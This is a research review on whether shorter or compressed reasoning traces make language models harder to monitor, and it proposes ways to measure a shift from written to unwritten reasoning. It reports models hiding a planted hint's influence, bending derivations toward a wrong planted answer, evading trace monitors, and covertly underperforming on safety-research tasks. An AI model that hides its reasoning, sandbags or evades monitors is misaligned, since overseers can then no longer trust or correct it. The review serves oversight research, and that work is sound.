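With heavy compression (a 512-token target), the share of cued answers in which the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's trace ignored the cue rose from 6% to 40%. The cue still changed the model's answers at least as often as before. On a question about a patient with a high fever and rigid muscles, the original and compressed versions both chose the wrong drug that the cue had named. The original trace gave the cue as the reason, while the compressed trace gave clinical reasons for the same drug. In Qwen3-4B, the share of cases in which the trace kept the cue but treated it as confirmation of the model's own conclusion rose from 11% to 37%.

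Earlier results on length penalties were mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and others in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though some models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. They also cite Kaufmann and others, who predicted in 2026 that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

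All three models in the new experiment had learned to write long traces before the length training began, so the results apply to a later stage of training than instruction tuning. The experiment also leaves out long tasks in which a model uses tools and might pursue a hidden goal, because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably.

### Hints at each stage of training

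Arav Dhoot (2026) tested the OLMo 3 model family at each stage of training, from the base model through supervised instruction tuning, direct preference optimisation and RLVR. He planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of metadata next to each question and recorded how often the model chose it. Gemini 3 Flash then judged what share of the responses that chose it had traces concealing the hint's influence. The test used 100 MMLU-Pro questions that the base model could usually answer, with 20 responses per question at each stage.

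The base model followed the hint in about one response in ten and had the highest concealment rate of the four. But most of the concealment was a formatting failure. In 85% of the concealing responses, the trace ran on for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, and never discussed the metadata. In another 9%, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, and in 6% it wrote no reasoning at all. Training could cut the run-on text, like the filler words in the Search-R1 experiment, without removing any reasoning.

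After supervised tuning, the model followed the hint almost twice as often, but its concealment rate fell to 43%, the lowest of any stage. In about half of the responses Dhoot examined, it worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and then gave the planted answer anyway. Preference optimisation lowered the follow rate slightly and raised concealment back above 50%. The model now often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through, so its working led to the planted answer. Such a trace looks like a complete derivation, and counting its steps would reveal nothing unusual.

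RLVR produced the lowest rate at which the model followed hints, and barely changed the share of those hints that it concealed. The model must therefore have given fewer answers that were influenced by a hint it concealed.

The study is small and covers only one model family. The base model received a different prompt with three worked examples, so differences between it and the supervised version may reflect the change of format as well as the training. Claude estimated how often each pattern occurred, and Dhoot checked its judgements by hand. A smaller test on GPQA showed a similar rise and fall, with more noise.

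The hints were also simple, since a model can copy a letter without any calculation. In an earlier post, Dhoot repeated a test by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models. The models readily followed simple hints, but when a hint required computation, they had to write out that computation in the trace. An influence that takes one step is therefore much easier to leave out of a trace than one that takes several.

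### Preference training for faithful traces

Preference optimisation can also reward faithfulness directly. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several traces for each question, scored them with a faithfulness test, and trained models to prefer the highest-scoring trace to the lowest. This team, which is not the one that counted steps in Llama, used multiple-choice questions and instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

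One test inserts a mistake into a step, has the model rewrite the rest, and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall suggests that the model was relying on that step. The researchers read the Qwen traces with the greatest gains and found eight that improved sharply only on this test. All eight originally contained redundant explanation, and training shortened them from an average of 899 characters to 730. The answers were correct before and after training. The score may have risen because a trace with less repetition gives the model fewer places to recover the right value after a mistake.

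The researchers chose these eight cases for their large gains, so they are not typical. Qwen's average trace on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had 284 tokens before training and between 271 and 324 afterwards, depending on which test the researchers used to choose the traces. Individual scores can also change sharply with little visible cause. In one condensed example, about plant growth, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.99, although the abridged traces printed in the paper make nearly the same argument.

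The tests also conflict. Training on the inserted-mistake test lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 comparisons, probably because a model scores well on the first by reacting to changes and on the second by ignoring them. Whether shorter traces appear more or less faithful may therefore depend on which test is used.

### Sentences that the answer doesn't need

If a model can reach the same answer with a step deleted, a shorter trace could presumably leave that step out. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the trace at a time. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". They also gave the model each sentence alone, and they call the share of sentences that were enough to recover the original answer "sufficiency".

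| Model | Necessity, sentiment | Sufficiency, sentiment | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. They call reasoning "genuine" when written steps improve accuracy and individual steps matter, "scaffolding" when the steps improve accuracy but no individual step matters much, and "decoration" when neither is true.

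Low necessity doesn't prove that a step was useless when the model wrote it. In the trace 3+5=8; 8×2=16; 16−4=12; 12×3=36, deleting any of the first three equations leaves its result visible in the next one, and deleting the last leaves only one multiplication. Deleting any one equation could therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model had needed all four to reach it. The test measures how much one sentence adds to the rest of a finished trace, not whether the model could have skipped it.

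There is also a problem with o4-mini's high scores. The sentiment task has only two answers, positive and negative, so a model that guessed from a single sentence would match its original answer about half the time, but the recorded figure is 1.6%. The most likely explanation is that most of these trials ended without a usable answer, which would also make almost every sentence look necessary.

Kimi K2.5 has a similar problem in the test without a trace. The 94-point benefit that puts it in the "scaffolding" group on maths is probably in large part a failure to return answers in the expected form. It scored 0% on both tasks with three different prompts, although guessing should give about 50% on sentiment, and Baherwani's team found that the same model solved 92% of four-digit multiplications without a trace. Basu and Chakraborty instead conclude that it can't answer correctly without written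 steps.

### Traces that outlast their purpose

Conversely, a model can keep writing a trace it no longer needs. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule, but its traces often discussed other details without mentioning the rule.

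Arditi then forced the model to give its recommendation immediately, without a trace. With a trace, it had matched the hidden rule 99.5% of the time. This fell to 73.6% with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. If chance is 50%, the model kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over chance. Arditi attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the model relied partly on the trace.

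In the essay's explanation, a high reward during reinforcement learning strengthens everything in the response, including sentences that had no effect on the answer. Early in training, a trace that mentions the right attribute may help the model choose correctly. Once the model can apply the rule in a single forward pass, responses with and without that explanation earn the same reward. The reward then does not favor adding the explanation or removing irrelevant text, so whatever the model was writing by that point can persist.

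A decision could therefore move inside the model without shortening the trace, or the trace might shorten only much later. The essay's author expects that a length penalty in the loan task would eventually remove the trace, but warns that such penalties could encourage models to hide information in ordinary-looking text. If the penalty did remove the trace, a researcher who measured only length would conclude that the model stopped needing the trace when the penalty was applied, although it had already learned to manage without it.

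The loan rule takes very little computation, since the model only has to find one fact and act on it. So the experiment is evidence that a simple decision can become independent of its trace, but not that a long calculation can.

### Monitorability of current frontier models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This inference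 agrees with Dhoot's results on simple hints.

The overview doesn't attribute the decline in monitorability to anything in the model's training or architecture. Shorter output alone doesn't seem to explain it, because the model's system card reports lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). The decline also doesn't depend entirely on instructions to evade monitoring, because the card reports a decrease in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations too (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

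Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were concerned about Astra's use of a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Like latent tokens, the extra passes let a model perform more sequential operations without writing more text. The researchers worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, but they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

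Astra's traces can also fail to explain its behaviour when nobody has asked it to hide anything. OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work, according to the OpenAI report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in ordinary use, and in most of those sessions the trace contained no obvious decision to do worse. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, said there was no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly.

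The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to the system card discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and scored higher. Some of that reduction may come from shorter replies, since Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's developer guide describes the model as more concise by default. The two versions differ in too many ways to tell from these results whether shorter traces made monitoring harder.

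## How to measure a shift from written to unwritten reasoning

Researchers can more easily tell what changed if they compare two checkpoints (saved copies) of one model from before and after a single stage of training. They first need to show that the later checkpoint writes fewer operations in its whole response. Otherwise there may be no missing steps to look for inside the model.

### Choosing what to count

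Tokens are the easiest unit to count, but a model can write the same steps in fewer tokens or use many tokens for few steps. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), reasoning models' accuracy rose with the number of steps and fell with the number of tokens. The models often checked and reconsidered their work within a single step.

Sentences and paragraphs are closer to steps, but their number depends on layout. *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a step and describes four main ways to divide a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers that the model writes, or by asking a model to divide it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) divided the same 100 traces by paragraph and then by sentence, and the average count rose from 111.7 to 182.3.

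Most researchers split a trace into steps at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), although this can break up a piece of code or an algebraic derivation. That paper reduces the problem by counting a blank line only when it follows the end of a sentence. *StepWiser* (2025) points out that blank lines can also separate an explanation from its equation, so one step counts as two. If tuning teaches a model to put equations on separate lines, its step count could rise with no change in its reasoning.

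A model's own step labels have the opposite weakness. The instructions for dividing traces in *AbductionBench* (2026) require keeping any numbering the model used and forbid splitting a numbered item, so a numbered step that combines three operations would count as one.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divide some sentences into smaller parts and label each part by its function, such as reasoning, planning, restatement or reflection. They would split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" before "but", because the first part is a result and the second is a plan. These labels let researchers see whether a tuned model has dropped calculations or only restatements.

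When the solution is known, the operation is the best unit to measure. Researchers list the operations a problem requires and check which ones appear in the response. They should count intermediate results separately, because composed traces and last-operation traces leave out different things.

A typical GSM8K problem takes three or four steps, according to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025). The shorter traces in Sun's comparison averaged 4.5 steps, so even they could have included every necessary operation.

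Matching can go wrong when a problem has several solutions. If the reference solution adds 4 + 4 + 4 and the model writes 3 × 4, a simple matcher will report a missing operation. Researchers can reduce these errors by accepting several reference solutions and recording which one the model used.

### Checking automatic counts against human labels

Large experiments need a program or a language model to divide the traces, and few researchers have tested how well this works. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that validation of these methods "remains limited".

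*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a check of a program that splits reasoning traces into steps by looking for words such as "Now". The program divided 545 traces from a small reasoning model into an average of 62.1 steps each, and it agreed with GPT-5 Mini on 91.5% of the steps. Nearly all the others should have been split further, so the program missed at least five steps per trace on average. Because the reference labels came from GPT-5 Mini, the check doesn't show whether people would agree with the program or the model.

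The program also used a different list of words for each model. This is risky when comparing checkpoints, because tuning can change which words a model uses to start a step. If a program finds 95% of the base model's steps but only 75% of the tuned model's, two traces of 20 steps will appear to have 19 and 15. Researchers should therefore check the program's results on a sample of traces from each checkpoint. At least two people should mark the step boundaries independently, without knowing which checkpoint produced each trace.

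*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measures of agreement, names WindowDiff as one of two popular measures for comparing boundaries. *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval* (2024) gives its formula. A window of fixed size k moves through a text of N lines or sentences, and

WindowDiff = (number of windows in which the two boundary counts differ) / (N − k).

A score of 0 means the boundary counts agree in every window. k is usually half the average length of a human-marked segment. Suppose a trace has 12 sentences and a person puts boundaries after the third, sixth and ninth. With k = 2, there are ten windows. If a program misses the last boundary, the counts differ in two windows and the score is 0.2. The score is the same if the program puts that boundary one sentence too late. But only the first error changes the number of steps, from four to three. A study of trace length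 should therefore also report the average error in the step count for each checkpoint.

People don't always agree either. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) proposes judging automatic methods against how well people agree. In Lee's project, pairs of annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But one author had already drawn the boundaries for them, so this figure doesn't show that people would divide a trace the same way.

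The labels also need checking. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), three people labelled each of 84 passages with one of eight reasoning operations. At least two of them agreed on 81 passages, and GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of the 84. An error rate of about a quarter could hide a small change in the mix of operations.

### Running both checkpoints on the same questions

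Each checkpoint should answer the same questions several times with the same decoding settings and token limit. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* left out base models because they often repeated themselves or ignored instructions. A study of what tuning changes can't leave them out, so it needs another way to handle unusable responses.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a suitable design. It compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of similar size in the same pipeline, using a grammar that allows only answers in a valid format so that base models aren't marked down for formatting.

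The prompt should vary as well. Each checkpoint can receive plain text or a chat template, with or without worked examples, which gives four conditions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* retested tuned models with their own templates, but also had to turn a text-completion task into a question, so the template and the task changed together. If traces are shorter only with the template, the change is at least partly a response to format. Worked examples also affect accuracy, as Munjal and colleagues found, and models may copy the examples' length. Researchers can test for copying by comparing one set of examples with three steps each to another with six.

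For every response, researchers should count operations in the marked trace, in the visible reply and in both together. If the trace loses four operations and the reply gains four, the total hasn't changed. The counts should exclude anything a base model writes after its first final answer, such as a new question. Researchers should also report the valid reasoning rate and the shares of empty, missing and truncated traces, because the average over all responses can fall even if complete traces stay the same length.

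### Which questions to compare

Researchers could compare trace lengths on every question or only on questions that both checkpoints solve. Either comparison can be misleading, as two invented examples with 60 easy and 40 hard questions show.

In the first case, the base model solves every question, writing four operations on each easy one and eight on each hard one. The tuned model writes four operations on every question and solves only the easy ones. In the second case, both models write four operations on each easy question. On each hard question, the base model writes 12 operations, including false starts, and gets the answer wrong, while the tuned model writes the eight operations needed and gets it right.

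| Comparison | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5.6 → 4.0 | 7.2 → 5.6 |
| Questions both models solve | 4.0 → 4.0 | 4.0 → 4.0 |

The average over all questions falls by 1.6 operations in both examples, although the tuned model left out necessary steps only in the first. If we compare only the questions that both models solve, the drop disappears in both examples. That result is right for the second example but wrong for the first, where the restriction excludes every question on which the tuned model skipped a step.

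Researchers can tell the examples apart by sorting questions according to whether both models solve them, only the base model does, only the tuned model does, or neither does. The fall in length comes from questions that only the base model solves in the first example, and from questions that only the tuned model solves in the second. Real models don't solve the same questions on every attempt, and their failed attempts tend to be longer, so it is better to sort the questions with one set of responses and measure length with another.

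### Accuracy without a trace

If operations are missing from the whole response, the next measurement is the model's accuracy without a reasoning trace, before and after tuning. The test must prevent the model from writing out its working in the reply as well as in the marked trace.

A higher score after tuning may only mean that the model has learned to give an answer in the expected form. Suppose the base model gives a usable answer to half the questions and gets 40% of those right, so it scores 20%. If the tuned model gives a usable answer to every question and also gets 40% right, its score doubles even though it is no better at working out answers. The conflicting no-trace scores for Kimi K2.5 suggest how large this effect can be.

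Solved examples can control for the base model's unfamiliarity with the answer format. Researchers put perhaps ten problems in the prompt, with answers but no working, and give the same prompt to both checkpoints. The examples show the base model what kind of answer to give without changing its weights. If its score rises from 20% to 40%, matching the tuned model's, the apparent gain from tuning disappears. Any remaining gain is harder to explain by format, but it could still come from recall or a shortcut.

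The two scores come from the same questions, so a paired test is appropriate. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the results differ. If n₁ questions change from wrong to right and n₂ from right to wrong, then

χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂).

If 60 of 500 answers change from wrong to right and 40 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by four points and χ² is 4.0, just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

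No-trace accuracy can also stay the same when a model has internalised steps. A base model might be able to do two small sums in a single pass but write them out anyway because similar sums were written out in its training text. If tuning stops it from writing them out, it may do them internally with no change in its abilities.

### Cutting traces into tenths

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) applied the early-answer test at 10% intervals along each trace and measured accuracy at each point. It tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on the multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

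For a trace of L tokens, they kept the first d% (rounded up to a whole token), closed the reasoning block and recorded the probability of each answer letter y:

p(y | question, first d% of the trace), for d = 0, 10, 20 … 100.

The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. At d = 0 the trace is empty, so this point gives the model's accuracy without a trace. The researchers also recorded how much probability the model assigned to tokens other than the answer letters, which directly measures problems with the answer format.

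Accuracy on GPQA rose from 30.8–42.3% with no trace to 49.0–73.1% with the full trace, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. The gains were largest over the last 40% of the trace, so these models were not simply writing out answers they had already reached. But on 7–11% of GPQA questions, a model was right with no trace and wrong with the full one.

To find out what produced the gains, Ballon and colleagues replaced the traces with other text of the same length.

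| Text in the reasoning block | Change from no-trace accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the trace's content about the question, and length alone helped little. The small gain from shuffled tokens is unsurprising, since a shuffled trace can still contain the right numbers and terms.

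The formatting of a trace can affect measured accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped substantially when the last tenth of its trace was included. In 27% of its traces, the model had written a LaTeX command to box the final answer, which made it more likely to choose option A.

To compare two checkpoints with this method, researchers should plot accuracy against the number of operations or tokens as well as the percentage of the trace. Suppose both checkpoints reach the right answer after 300 tokens, but one stops at 600 tokens and the other at 400. On a percentage scale, the first reaches the answer at 50% and the second at 75%, although both needed the same amount of text.

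Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's partial trace to another model. Researchers could similarly give the tuned model's short trace to the base checkpoint. If the base checkpoint answers as accurately from this trace as from its own longer one, it can already do without the missing steps, and there is no need to suppose that tuning taught the model to do more internally.

The study covers only multiple-choice questions and two model families, and includes no base models. It shows how traces affect answers, but not whether they describe the computation that produced those answers. Forcing a model to stop reasoning also puts it in an unusual situation. The researchers added a sentence about limited time before Qwen had to answer, though the results were similar when they only closed the reasoning block.

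### Testing for the missing results

A curve that starts high could reflect internal calculation, recall or a shortcut. Researchers can look for the unwritten results by training probes on both checkpoints' hidden states. Each checkpoint should have its own probes, because tuning might change how a model stores a value without changing whether it computes it.

Researchers also need a control that shows how accurate a probe is when there is nothing to find. Sun and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled step numbers and got an average accuracy of 59%. Probes trained on the real numbers reached 83% to 93% at their best layers, even on responses in a different format.

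A successful probe still needs a causal check, such as Lin's patching test. In some cases, a replacement state changes the answer as predicted only when it holds a different intermediate result. If this happens more often after tuning, the model relies more on intermediate results it doesn't write down.

Sun and colleagues pushed Llama's hidden states towards those it normally has just before a final answer. Small pushes shortened its reasoning traces and changed accuracy by only about one point. A model may therefore write fewer steps because it has become more likely to stop.

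The last test uses problems with more operations, a different order of statements, or a change that defeats a likely shortcut, such as subtracting a variable. It needs to cover both checkpoints because the new problems may be harder. Failure on reordered problems doesn't establish that a model used a shortcut, because reordering can also disrupt real internal calculation, as with Yu's reversed equations.

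### Scores for faithfulness and efficiency

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much a model relies on each part of its written trace. (A different Liu led the experiments on skipping steps.) First, a language model works out which earlier steps are enough to derive each step and the answer. In the trace

3+5=8; 8×2=16; 8 is even; 16−4=12; 12×3=36,

the subtraction needs only the second step. Nothing needs the remark that 8 is even, so it is off the path to the answer.

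The researchers then remove earlier steps and measure how far the model's predictions for the next token change. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For each step, they add up two quantities over its tokens:

D₁ = Σ KL(prediction from all earlier steps ‖ prediction from the necessary steps)

D₂ = Σ KL(prediction from the necessary steps ‖ prediction from the question alone).

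Every prediction also uses the question and whatever the model has already written of the current step. D₁ is large when the model relies on steps that shouldn't matter, and D₂ is large when it relies on those that should. With D = D₁ + D₂, summed over all steps and the answer,

unfaithfulness = D₁ / D

inefficiency = (the part of D that comes from off-path steps) / D.

The answer has its own unfaithfulness score, based on its tokens alone.

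Liu and colleagues tested the scores on five instruction-tuned models. In one test, they told the model privately that an expert agreed with its original answer and asked it not to mention this. For Qwen3-30B on competition maths problems, answer unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but unfaithfulness across the whole trace did not. When they asked for no redundant reasoning, inefficiency fell from 35.6% to 17.7% and the average response shrank from 601 tokens to 481.

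Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. Removing all off-path steps and having the model answer again changed accuracy by no more than half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions, with and without the off-path steps. The version trained without them gave responses to maths problems that were about 5% shorter, with the same accuracy of 78.2%. Training can therefore shorten a trace by removing steps that weren't needed to reach the answer.

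The scores depend heavily on the setup. In most of the experiments, the models had to write numbered steps with fixed headings. When Qwen3-30B could choose its own format, its answer unfaithfulness was 9.2%, about three times as high as with the fixed format. A base model and a tuned model could therefore get different scores just because their writing styles differ. The choice of questions also affects the scores. Qwen3-30B's inefficiency was 35.6% in the redundancy test but 8.4% in a separate test on the same dataset, probably because the redundancy test required responses that already had off-path steps. The scores also rely on a language model to label which steps are necessary. Three models largely agreed on the labels, but they could share the same mistakes.

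The scores can't detect a result that a model computes from the question and never writes, because they describe how the model uses the steps it has written. When the model writes only an answer, D is zero and both ratios are undefined. If the answer's own D falls after tuning, the answer depends less on the trace than it did before, but recall and shortcuts would have the same effect as internal calculation.

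### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what researchers should find after tuning if each explanation alone is true. No-trace accuracy means accuracy when the examples in both prompts give only the answer.

| Explanation | Operations in the whole response | No-trace accuracy | Early-answer curve | Unwritten results in hidden states | Longer or altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
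| Fewer words per step | Same | Same | Same per operation | No change | No change |
| Fewer repeats and checks | Necessary ones stay | Same | Same up to the first answer, then ends sooner | No change | Little change, unless checks had caught errors |
| Merged steps | Same, but with fewer results shown | Same or slightly higher | Rises in larger jumps | Appear just before a merged step ends | More errors when a merged step gets too large |
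| Steps moved to the reply | Same | Same | Low at the end of the trace, then rises in the reply | No change | No change |
| Internalisation | Fewer | Higher, or already high | Needs fewer written operations | Present, and changing them changes the answer | Accuracy falls gradually as chains grow |
| Recall or a shortcut | Fewer | Higher on familiar problems | Needs fewer written operations | Absent, or changing them has no effect | Accuracy falls sharply when the pattern changes |
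| Output cut off | Fewer, with no proper ending | Same | Same until the cut | No change | More cut-offs as chains grow |

The first two columns of results rule out several explanations with little effort. The last two are usually needed to distinguish internalisation from recall or a shortcut, because recall and shortcuts can raise no-trace accuracy and change the early-answer curve in the same way internalisation does. More than one explanation may also apply to the same model, so researchers should look at results for each type of operation before averaging them.

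### An invented case

Suppose a base model writes six operations on each of 500 generated problems, and its tuned version writes only the last four. Both solve 90% of the problems. All traces are complete, and the replies contain only the answer, so the missing steps have not moved into the replies. The table shows two invented sets of results that the tuned model might produce in further tests.

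| Test | Base model | Tuned model, result A | Tuned model, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two operations only, no trace, no examples | 15% | 92% | 47% |
| First two operations only, no trace, ten bare-answer examples | 48% | 93% | 49% |
| Replacing the state that should hold the second result changes the answer as predicted | 5% | 68% | 6% |
| Full problem with a trace, statements in a new order | 89% | 86% | 41% |

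The two no-trace tests require only the result of the first two operations, because those are the ones the tuned model no longer writes. A test of the whole six-operation problem would also require the four operations it still writes.

Result A suggests internalisation. The tuned model is much better than the base model at the two missing operations, even when the base model has seen the answer format. The tuned model's later steps usually depend on an unwritten value, and it still solves the problems when the statements are reordered. The evidence would be weaker without the replacement test, because a model could have memorised the results of common pairs of operations.

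In result B, no-trace accuracy also rises after tuning, from 15% to 47%, but the base model reaches 48% with the examples, so tuning taught the answer format and little else. Replacing the state has almost no effect, and accuracy falls sharply when the statements are moved, which is consistent with a shortcut. The researchers might then find, for instance, that their generator always repeated the second result in the last sentence of the problem, and that the tuned model had learned to copy it from there.

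The conclusion would be different again if the base model had scored 93% with the examples and the replacement test had still given 68% after tuning. The tuned model would then be computing the two results without writing them, but the base model could already do those operations in a single pass. Tuning would have changed which steps the model writes out, but there would be no evidence that it had increased how much the model can compute internally.
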